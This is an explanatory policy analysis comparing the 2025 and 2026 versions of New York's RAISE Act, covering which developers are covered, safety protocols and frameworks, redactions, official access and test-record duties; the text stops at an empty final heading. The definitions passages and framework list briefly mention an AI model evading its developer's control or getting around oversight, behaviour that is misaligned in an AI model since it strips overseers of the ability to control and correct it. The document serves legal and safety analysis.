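# New York's RAISE Act: publishing safety protocols and keeping test records

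## The two versions of the law and whom each covers

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law regulating the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026. The versions differ so much that a statement about "the RAISE Act" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it refers to.

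The December version (the 2025 text) appears in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It required large developers to show state officials, on request, a nearly unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, the document describing how they guard against disaster. It also required them to keep test records detailed enough for other people to repeat the tests. The legislature passed both duties and the governor signed them, but neither is in the March version (the 2026 text), which appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The March version repeals the whole of the earlier one and applies from 1 January 2027, so New York has no RAISE Act in operation in early December 2026.

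### From A6453 to the replacement

The bill began in March 2025 as A6453 in the Assembly, sponsored by Alex Bores, and S6953 in the Senate, sponsored by Andrew Gounardes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores listed four things AI labs should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The first print of the bill, on the New York State Senate site, had provisions for all four and also forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of disaster.

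The sponsors amended the bill twice in June. The 3 June print, also on the New York State Senate site, gave the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services (DHSES) a role in oversight and limited the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The 9 June print removed the annual outside audit, the whistleblower section, and the duties on companies that were only setting out to train a model big enough to bring them under the law. According to MultiState, Bores's office argued that existing labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, as the timeline in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* records.

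People often describe the RAISE Act as a successor to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the state's governor vetoed, and Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* does too. That description concerns political origins and does not by itself show that New York's drafters reused California's wording. The negotiations over Hochul's signature provide much more direct evidence of borrowing from SB 53, the weaker law that California enacted in 2025.

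Those negotiations ran late, and the bill did not reach the governor until 9 December. According to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it would have died by pocket veto if she had not acted by the end of the year. New York governors can use such a position to bargain for "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature in return takes up a second bill with the agreed changes. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening offer was a complete rewrite that followed SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators won some things back. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they *handle* risks, where Hochul's draft said *approach*. A new state office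 will oversee the law.

According to City & State, two large losses for the sponsors were the use of computing cost to decide which companies the law covers and the ban on releasing unsafe models. The sponsors also lost the requirement to keep test records and officials' access to a fuller protocol, though neither that article nor the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mentioned these changes.

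Hochul explained in her signing memo that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In a separate statement, reported by Andrews, she praised the law for creating a "unified benchmark" with California. The complaint about specificity has some basis. The 2025 text relies on phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce the risk", while the 2026 text lists ten topics that a developer's published document must address. But the complaint doesn't explain the removal of the test records well, since that duty was among the more concrete ones in the bill. The wish to match California explains the change better, because Hochul started from California's text and the final law omits the provisions that legislators did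 not win back.

Hochul signed the June text unaltered on 19 December. The agreed changes had no legal force until the second bill passed. The Senate approved that bill, S8828, on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March. It reached Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

### Eight days in March

The 2025 text became law on 19 December and was to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The replacement reached the governor on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March.

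On the plain wording, the 2025 text was probably in force from 19 March, the ninetieth day, until 27 March 2026. On 27 March, a section of the 2026 text took effect that moved the 2025 law's start date to 1 January 2027, and nothing in the bill backdates that change. Another section repeals the 2025 text and takes effect on the same date as the 2025 law. Read literally, the repeal will therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, when the 2025 text would otherwise come back into force.

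Some records fit this reading. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a copy of one section of the old statute, carries the note "NB Effective March 19, 2026". A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* (2026), lists entry into force on that day, but with the status "in grace period", a term with no equivalent in the statute. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) lists three other 2025 acts for 19 March but not the RAISE Act. This is only weak evidence against the reading, because the list may not be complete. The current official statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), shows only the new article with its 2027 date.

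The 2025 text was probably in force for eight days, but there is no known case of anyone relying on it, and no court or state office appears to have addressed the gap. It would matter mainly to a developer that began deploying a new frontier model in those eight days, since the duties to have a protocol and keep test records applied "before deploying".

Secondary accounts from the weeks around the signing are unreliable because several of them mix versions of the bill, so details are best checked against the bill texts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a mandatory annual audit among the law's requirements. That audit was in the prints of March and 3 June, but the sponsors removed it before either house voted. The same summary combines the audit with the fines from the December deal, which no version of the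 law did. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* names A6453-A, the superseded print of 3 June, as the bill Hochul signed, and gives a start date of 1 July 2027, which matches neither version. Alston & Bird gave the old date of 19 March 2026 but described the law as closely tracking California's, which is true only of the replacement.

### Which companies each version covers

Both versions set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, but the 2025 text also required a frontier model to have a compute cost above $100 million. That cost covered only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them. It excluded failed runs and earlier experiments, and a company that owned its chips still had to use rental prices.

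The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. At higher prices, any model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. If prices are lower, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law, so the cost condition would have exempted more models as prices fell.

The 2025 text also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

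The 2025 text regulated large developers, defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Any company that trained a frontier model from scratch already met the spending requirement, because a single such model cost that much. The requirement made a difference only for companies that produced all their frontier models by distillation. If each model cost $10 million, such a company would have become a large developer with its eleventh model.

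The 2026 text replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, including publishing a frontier AI framework, which replaces the protocol. The count of operations now includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Distilled models have no separate category, so a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Both versions exempt universities doing academic research, though the 2026 exemption is for those in New York.

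MultiState judged that both versions cover the most advanced developers. City & State pointed to companies that raise huge sums from investors while earning little, and to Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. These views are compatible because the gap left by the revenue test concerns newcomers. A start-up that spends $300 million training its first frontier model and has almost no sales would have been subject to every duty in the 2025 text before deploying the model. Under the 2026 text, it must publish a short transparency report on the model and report serious incidents, but the framework duty does not apply. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, that duty begins in 2028. The revenue test is wider in one respect, because a small lab inside a high-revenue corporate group counts as large whatever it spent on training.

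### What counts as disaster, and what counts as deployment

The 2025 text uses the defined term "critical harm" for the outcomes it is meant to prevent, and the 2026 text uses "catastrophic risk".

| | Critical harm (2025 text) | Catastrophic risk (2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property; a fall in share value does not count |
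| Must it come from one incident? | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| A model acting without meaningful human involvement | Conduct amounting to any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft |
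| Loss of control | Not a separate ground | A model evading the control of its developer or user |

The 2026 text halves the number of victims required for critical harm, which broadens the definition for a single attack, but it also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which narrows it. If a model acting on its own carried out thousands of separate thefts that together cost $1.2 billion, that could be critical harm under the 2025 text, but it would meet the 2026 definition only if the thefts counted as one incident. The 2026 text also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exclusion matters for weapons, where much of the argument is about how much a model adds to what a determined person could look up.

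The 2025 text had a different test for harm that a human inflicts with a model's help. The 3 June print held a developer responsible if its activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". In the text that passed, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The human's conduct also had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and one that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. This standard is much harder to meet, and the legislature had accepted it months before Hochul's rewrite.

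The definition of "deploy" matters more for when the duties apply. In the 2025 text, it meant using a frontier model or making one foreseeably available to others, except to train or develop the model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. A company whose staff used an unreleased model for ordinary business was therefore deploying it, and needed its protocol and safeguards in place first. Even using a finished model to help build its successor may have counted, because the exception for development covered "the frontier model" itself and mentioned other models only for evaluation.

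Under the 2026 text, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The transparency report on a new model is therefore due at release, even if the developer's engineers have already been using the model for months. A large frontier developer's framework must still cover the risks from internal use, and the developer must send the new state office periodic summaries of any assessments it makes of those risks.

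## Publishing the safety protocol and showing it to officials

The 2025 text required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol, implement it and publish it in redacted form before deploying a frontier model. The 2026 text still requires large companies to publish a similar document, called the frontier AI framework, but it does not expressly give officials the right to see more than the public sees.

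### The protocol in the 2025 text

The bill as signed, on the New York State Senate site, lists five things that a protocol had to do:

1. Describe reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if they worked.
2. Describe reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, including by sophisticated attackers.
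3. Describe in detail the testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. Enable the developer or a third party to comply with the rest of the law.
5. Designate senior staff responsible for compliance.

The third item is the most demanding. The tests had to address the model as released and whether someone could raise the risk by modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. They also had to address whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user.

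The word "reasonable" in the first two items gave the attorney general a possible basis for challenging a protocol's substance, since a document describing weak protections arguably failed the definition. It also made it hard to predict what the duty required. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck judged that New York's shorter list left developers with more discretion than California's law did, but also more uncertainty about how to comply. Gluck added that neither law required any particular test.

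Before deployment, the developer had to publish the protocol conspicuously. It could redact a passage when necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect public safety, so far as it could reasonably predict the danger
- to protect trade secrets
- to keep back information that state or federal law makes confidential
- to protect the privacy of employees or customers
- to keep back other information whose release state or federal law controls

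Trade secrets alone could have justified extensive redactions. The definition included any "method, technique, process, procedure, program, or code" that had economic value because others did not know it, provided the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An unpublished testing method could easily qualify. The developer initially decided which redactions were necessary and did not have to explain them.

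Officials then had two ways of seeing the protocol. The developer had to send the attorney general and DHSES the same redacted version that the public could read. If they asked, it also had to grant them access to the protocol with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". They could ask without suspecting a violation. The developer therefore could not withhold a passage from officials who asked by citing trade secrets, public safety, privacy or state confidentiality law, unless a federal law separately required the redaction.

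Summaries often blur these two steps. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that developers had to make unredacted versions available to both offices but did not mention a request, so readers may think companies had to send them in. Kilpatrick came closer, writing that the developer kept an unredacted version and made it available "upon request". Neither summary's sentence on access mentions the federal exception.

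The access clause set no deadline for answering a request. It used the words "grant access", while the clause on the redacted copy used "transmit", so a developer could probably have shown officials the document on its own premises without handing over a copy.

The developer had to review the protocol once a year, taking account of changes in its models' capabilities and in industry best practice, and modify it if necessary. After a material modification, it had to publish the protocol again "in the same manner", which presumably meant sending officials the new redacted copy too. The text set no deadline for republishing and did not require the developer to give reasons for the change.

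### The framework in the 2026 text

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The replacement bill, also on the New York State Senate site, requires the framework to describe in detail how the developer handles ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework
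2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
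7. securing unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, against tampering or theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that these processes happen
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the commentator Borgia found many conceptual similarities between the protocol and the framework, with more emphasis in the framework on assessing and mitigating risk. That is fair as a comparison of topics, and the framework also covers matters the protocol's definition left out, such as thresholds and internal use. But the 2026 text has no counterpart to "reasonable protections", so a framework that described weak mitigations in full detail would seem to satisfy the publication duty. The text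 also no longer explicitly requires a detailed testing procedure.

The timing also differs, because a protocol had to be in place before deployment, whereas any company that counts as large has an ongoing duty to maintain a framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer materially modifies it, the new version and a justification must be published within thirty days, so the public may learn of a change some weeks after it takes effect.

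A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Cybersecurity and national security are newly named grounds, and privacy is no longer a separate ground. The larger change is that the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must also keep the redacted text for five years.

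The 2026 text does not expressly give the attorney general or DIGIT, the new state office, a right to read that missing text. The developer does not have to send officials the framework, though DIGIT may consider a rule requiring it. The attorney general may be able to compel documents in an investigation or a lawsuit, but that power would have to come from other law. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), developers publish frameworks on their websites but send incident reports, risk assessments and registration statements to DIGIT.

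These rules closely follow California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks the two laws require as identical, which is nearly right, though New York's legislators won slightly stronger wording. SB 53 has the same thirty-day rule and duty to describe redactions. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists other differences, but they concern matters outside the frameworks, such as whistleblowers, registration and the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer could probably write one framework for both states.

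By contrast, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

### One passage under both texts

Suppose a passage in a developer's document describes a test in which the company gives volunteers with no training in biology ten laboratory tasks relevant to making a pathogen. Half of the volunteers may use the model. If they complete at least three more tasks on average than the others, the company treats the model as dangerous and holds back its release. The passage lists all ten tasks.

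The company could redact the list of tasks under either text, because the list might help someone plan an attack. The threshold of three tasks is harder to hide on that ground, since the number tells an attacker very little. The company would more likely call it a trade secret. If it redacts both, this is who sees what:

| Reader | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The passage without the tasks or the threshold, and possibly no explanation | The same gaps, with a note on what kind of information is missing and why |
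| Attorney general | The public version, sent by the developer; the tasks and threshold on request | The public version |
| State office | DHSES: the same as the attorney general | DIGIT: the public version |

The 2026 text is slightly better for the public but much worse for officials. With the fuller copy required by the 2025 text, DHSES could have asked a biologist whether the ten tasks were the right ones and whether a margin of three was too lenient. DIGIT can ask the developer the same questions, but the framework provisions don't require the developer to reveal the passage. Even under the 2025 text, state officials might not have seen any classified tasks supplied by a federal laboratory.

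A developer can also avoid redaction by writing less. The 2026 text requires it to describe how it handles "defining and assessing thresholds", and a company could argue that a detailed account of its method is enough, without listing the tasks or giving the number. It would then have redacted nothing and would not need a note about redactions. The 2025 text made this harder because it required the testing procedure itself in detail, but a company might still have kept the task list in a separate manual and argued that the manual was not part of the protocol.

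If the developer later raises the threshold from three tasks to five and the change is material, the 2026 text requires a justification. But with the number redacted, the public might learn only that the company had revised its biological threshold because of new research. Under the 2025 text, the public might have learned nothing, but officials could have asked for the new version and seen the new threshold.

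### Objections and replies

Industry groups opposed these duties before either state had enacted them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Hochul in June 2025 to veto the New York bill. Its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, argued that the bill would harm innovation and competitiveness without effectively improving public safety, according to States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said the "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" in California's bill would add operational burdens.

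One of the more specific objections is that publication could let rivals copy an unpublished testing method, or learn from figures on how much a company's models speed up its own research. Both texts address this by letting the developer redact trade secrets. But the redacted material may be the most useful for judging the risk, and only the 2025 text let officials ask to read it.

The other worry is that publication could help attackers. Both texts address this by allowing redactions for public safety. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) treat the risks of disclosure as something to weigh for each kind of information, and they intend their scheme for private reports to regulators as well as public documents. The 2025 text similarly provided for one version of the protocol for the public and a fuller one for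 officials, which seems the better answer to both objections. The 2026 text reserves confidential reporting for other things, such as summaries of the risks from internal use.

Developers had some reason to worry about the officials' copy. The 2025 text had no clause exempting that copy from New York's freedom of information law, while the 2026 text has such a clause for incident reports and internal-use assessments. A similar exemption for protocols would have addressed the concern without ending officials' access.

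Lekas's complaint about extra burdens also raises the question of what a legal duty adds, since leading companies already publish safety frameworks. Brookings accepts that much of California's law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and regards this as leveling the playing field. New York's legislature gave a similar answer in the findings that open the 2026 text, acknowledging that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily but finding that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) offers some support for this finding. It counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, which varied in scope and detail, and cited a study that found companies inconsistent in keeping their earlier voluntary commitments.

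Some critics think requiring companies to publish their protocols is not enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that advocates AI safety laws, says in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that much of what regulators and the public know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up. Snyder supports a bill introduced in New York in late October 2026 that would have state-licensed examiners evaluate companies' safety practices. By contrast, John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes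 too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### What companies publish in practice

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so its first year is the closest thing to a trial of New York's 2026 text. Companies' safety frameworks were thin just before the law applied. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54%.

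The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, and the scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The details matter more for New York, because the law makes companies describe their thresholds, and readers won't learn much if those thresholds are vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

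Zhu studied how companies revise these documents. He collected every public version he could retrieve from the same number of developers, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and checked each material change against the company's own account of what it had changed. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, and a reader could not properly identify 252 of them (64%) from the account. For 134 of those, the account pointed to the right group of commitments, and for the other 118 it gave no usable sign. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes, excluding newly added commitments, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also left weakenings out of their accounts more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

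Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be off. The finding that weakening predominates held up when Zhu had different models repeat part of the work.

California's duty to justify changes does not seem to have helped so far. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in those made after, although eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. Whether that breached SB 53 depends partly on what counts as a "material modification", which the law does not define.

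Anthropic keeps a changelog for the compliance framework it first issued in December 2025. The June 2026 entry resembles the invented example above: the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this reason whether the threshold went up or down. Anthropic had also withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could not compare them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. New York's 2026 text, like California's law, requires only the new version and a justification.

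No one appears to have measured how much companies redact from the frameworks they publish under SB 53. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework, and that the group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with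 the model. Publishing the framework made it possible for an outside group to make a precise accusation. But the two sides disagreed about what the commitment meant, and officials with an unredacted copy would have faced the same ambiguous wording.

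## Keeping test records so that others can repeat the tests

A safety protocol describes how a company intends to test a model, while test records show which tests it ran and the results. The 2025 text required companies to keep these records, but this requirement gave no outsider a right to see them. The 2026 text relies on public summaries instead.

### The clause phrase by phrase

The bill as signed, on the New York State Senate site, required large developers, before deploying a frontier model, to record "information on the specific tests and test results" used in certain assessments. The information had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to record it "as and when reasonably possible" and keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

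The words "as and when reasonably possible" qualify the duty to record test details, but not the duty to keep the records. They allowed for details that a company could not record at once, or at all, such as the methods of an outside laboratory that refused to share them. A company might also have argued that its release schedule left no time for full notes. That argument looks weak because the clause is on a list of things to do before deployment, but the text does not define "reasonably".

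The words "specific tests and test results" ruled out a general assurance, such as a note that the company had tested for biological risks and found them acceptable. But a developer had to keep only "information on" the tests, so it could probably have kept a full description and the scores without storing every answer the model gave.

How long a developer had to keep records depended on when deployment ended. The 2025 text counted a company's own use as deployment, so the five years after deployment would not have started while staff still used a model that customers could no longer use. The text is unclear about when deployment ends for models whose weights anyone can download, because other people's copies stay in use after the developer takes the files down.

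### Which tests the clause covered

The first print of the bill, from March 2025, and the New York State Senate's copy of the 3 June print applied the record-keeping duty to "any assessment of the frontier model". Read literally, that would have covered a coding benchmark a company ran for marketing. The 9 June print, which became law, limited the duty to assessments "required by this section or the developer's safety and security protocol".

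The section itself requires very little testing. It forbids deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it requires a yearly review of the protocol. A company could hardly comply with either rule without some assessment, but the section does not specify one. In practice, the company's own protocol would have determined most of what it had to record.

Suppose an engineer tries some chemistry questions on an unreleased model and finds that it gives good advice on making a nerve agent. The earlier wording would have required the company to record that test if it counted as an assessment, while the final wording would have required a record only if the company's protocol called for tests of that kind. The change spared companies from documenting thousands of harmless tests, which was a reasonable aim. Limiting the requirement to tests bearing on critical harm would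 have achieved the same thing without letting each company decide, through its own protocol, which tests to record.

### Who the third parties were

No print of the bill defines "third parties", but in the early prints an independent auditor was an obvious candidate. In the New York State Senate's copy of the March print, a large developer had to hire one every year to check its compliance with the section that contained the test-record duty. The auditor could see whatever unredacted material the job required. The audit report had to assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, list any violations, and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

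An auditor with that access could have read the test records and judged whether they were detailed enough, but the bill did not require the auditor to repeat any test. The 3 June print kept the audit and added DHSES as a recipient of the report. The 9 June print removed the audit but kept the words "third parties" in the clause on test records.

After that change, the phrase could only determine how detailed the records had to be. A developer had to write them as if a competent stranger might need to follow them, but no researcher or rival company could demand to see them. Officials had no express right to see them either, because the clause on their access covers only the protocol. They could have read how a company planned to test whether its model would help with weapons, but not the results, unless the company volunteered them or the attorney general obtained them in an investigation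 under other law.

The records would still have had some use. If a model contributed to an attack two years after its release, they would have shown whether the company's tests had revealed the danger. Requiring companies to write them beforehand also makes it harder to construct a flattering account later. But these benefits depend on someone reading the records, and the final text did not ensure that anyone would.

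### What repeating a test takes

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks for many of the details that someone repeating a test would need. A usable record would include at least these:

- **The exact model version.** A company may test an early version and release a later one.
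- **The questions and prompts,** word for word.
- **The tools and surrounding software,** such as web search, a place to run code, or a program that stores the model's notes.
- **The settings,** including how long the model may reason.
- **The number of attempts,** and how the tester combined them. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.
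- **The grading rules,** and who or what applied them.
- **The safeguards in force.** A model may score badly on dangerous questions because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter makes it refuse, and the second kind of low score gives little comfort if someone later gets around the filter.

The clause required only that others be able to replicate the procedure. They might follow it exactly and get a different result, because models usually answer with some randomness. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two correctly run tests will differ by seven points or more about a third of the time. Under the law, such a difference was not a fault. A good record helps a reader judge whether the gap is due to chance or to something the second tester did differently.

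Differences in test procedure can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures.

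ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its account of an earlier model. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one. At low effort, it scored only 17.5% on the standard setup.

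A record that named only the model and the benchmark would therefore fit scores from below 20% to almost 100%. ARC Prize uses both setups, the standard one to compare models on equal terms and the adapted one to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the adapted figure is probably more relevant, since a malicious user would have those features too. The choice isn't obvious even to a developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before it switched on the same two features.

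ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, so the 2025 clause would have covered it only if a developer's protocol relied on it. But tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or laboratory work also use tools and long sequences of steps, and the same kinds of choices affect their results.

### When a good record is not enough

Some tests are hard to repeat however good the record is. The 2025 text required a developer to keep information about tests, but not the model itself. Once a company withdraws a model and deletes its weights, nobody can run the test on that model again. The records kept for five years after withdrawal would then have allowed only a review of the documented test or the same test on a successor. McCaslin and colleagues write that even a very detailed public report may not allow replication if the developer used a private version of the model, private software or private questions.

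Repeating a test can also be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best standard run. Repeating a trial with volunteers, such as the hypothetical one with ten laboratory tasks in the previous section, would also require new people, because the original group would have had practice.

Hazardous questions pose a different problem, because a tester would need the ten tasks to repeat that trial, and the list could help someone make a pathogen. The 2025 text did not require developers to publish test records, so detail and safety would have conflicted only when an outsider asked for the list. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. This would have suited New York's clause well, because it gives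 a specific outsider the material and a reason to look at it.

### How much test detail developers publish

Companies keep their internal records private, so studies can examine only what companies publish. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

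At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria for at least one test. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven. Each report met fewer criteria on any single test. Counting criteria met at least partly, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, the Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question or full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and an outsider would need both to repeat the tests.

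Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find faults in laboratory procedures, show why such details matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the group behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

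The study covers three reports, one kind of risk and one kind of test, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, gives less reason for optimism. It gathered public results for 5,816 models and checked each for a minimal set of settings that someone would need to run the test again. These were the amount of randomness and the maximum length of output, plus, for tests of models acting as agents, a few details of the software, plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings.

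Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside evaluators did. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results, the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

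The two studies show that outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's tests from public information, so access to fuller records would have helped them considerably. But this does not mean that companies would have broken New York's clause. The figures cover benchmarks of every kind, most of which a safety protocol would never mention. Some blanks may reflect what the database failed to collect from a company's report, and a developer that publishes no settings may still have them in its internal logs.

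Outside testing does not reliably fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that companies' reports on new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail on their methods. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% on a criterion about having third parties replicate tests. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only if it decides a release needs deeper testing and outside evaluation is "available and feasible".

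### What the 2026 text requires instead

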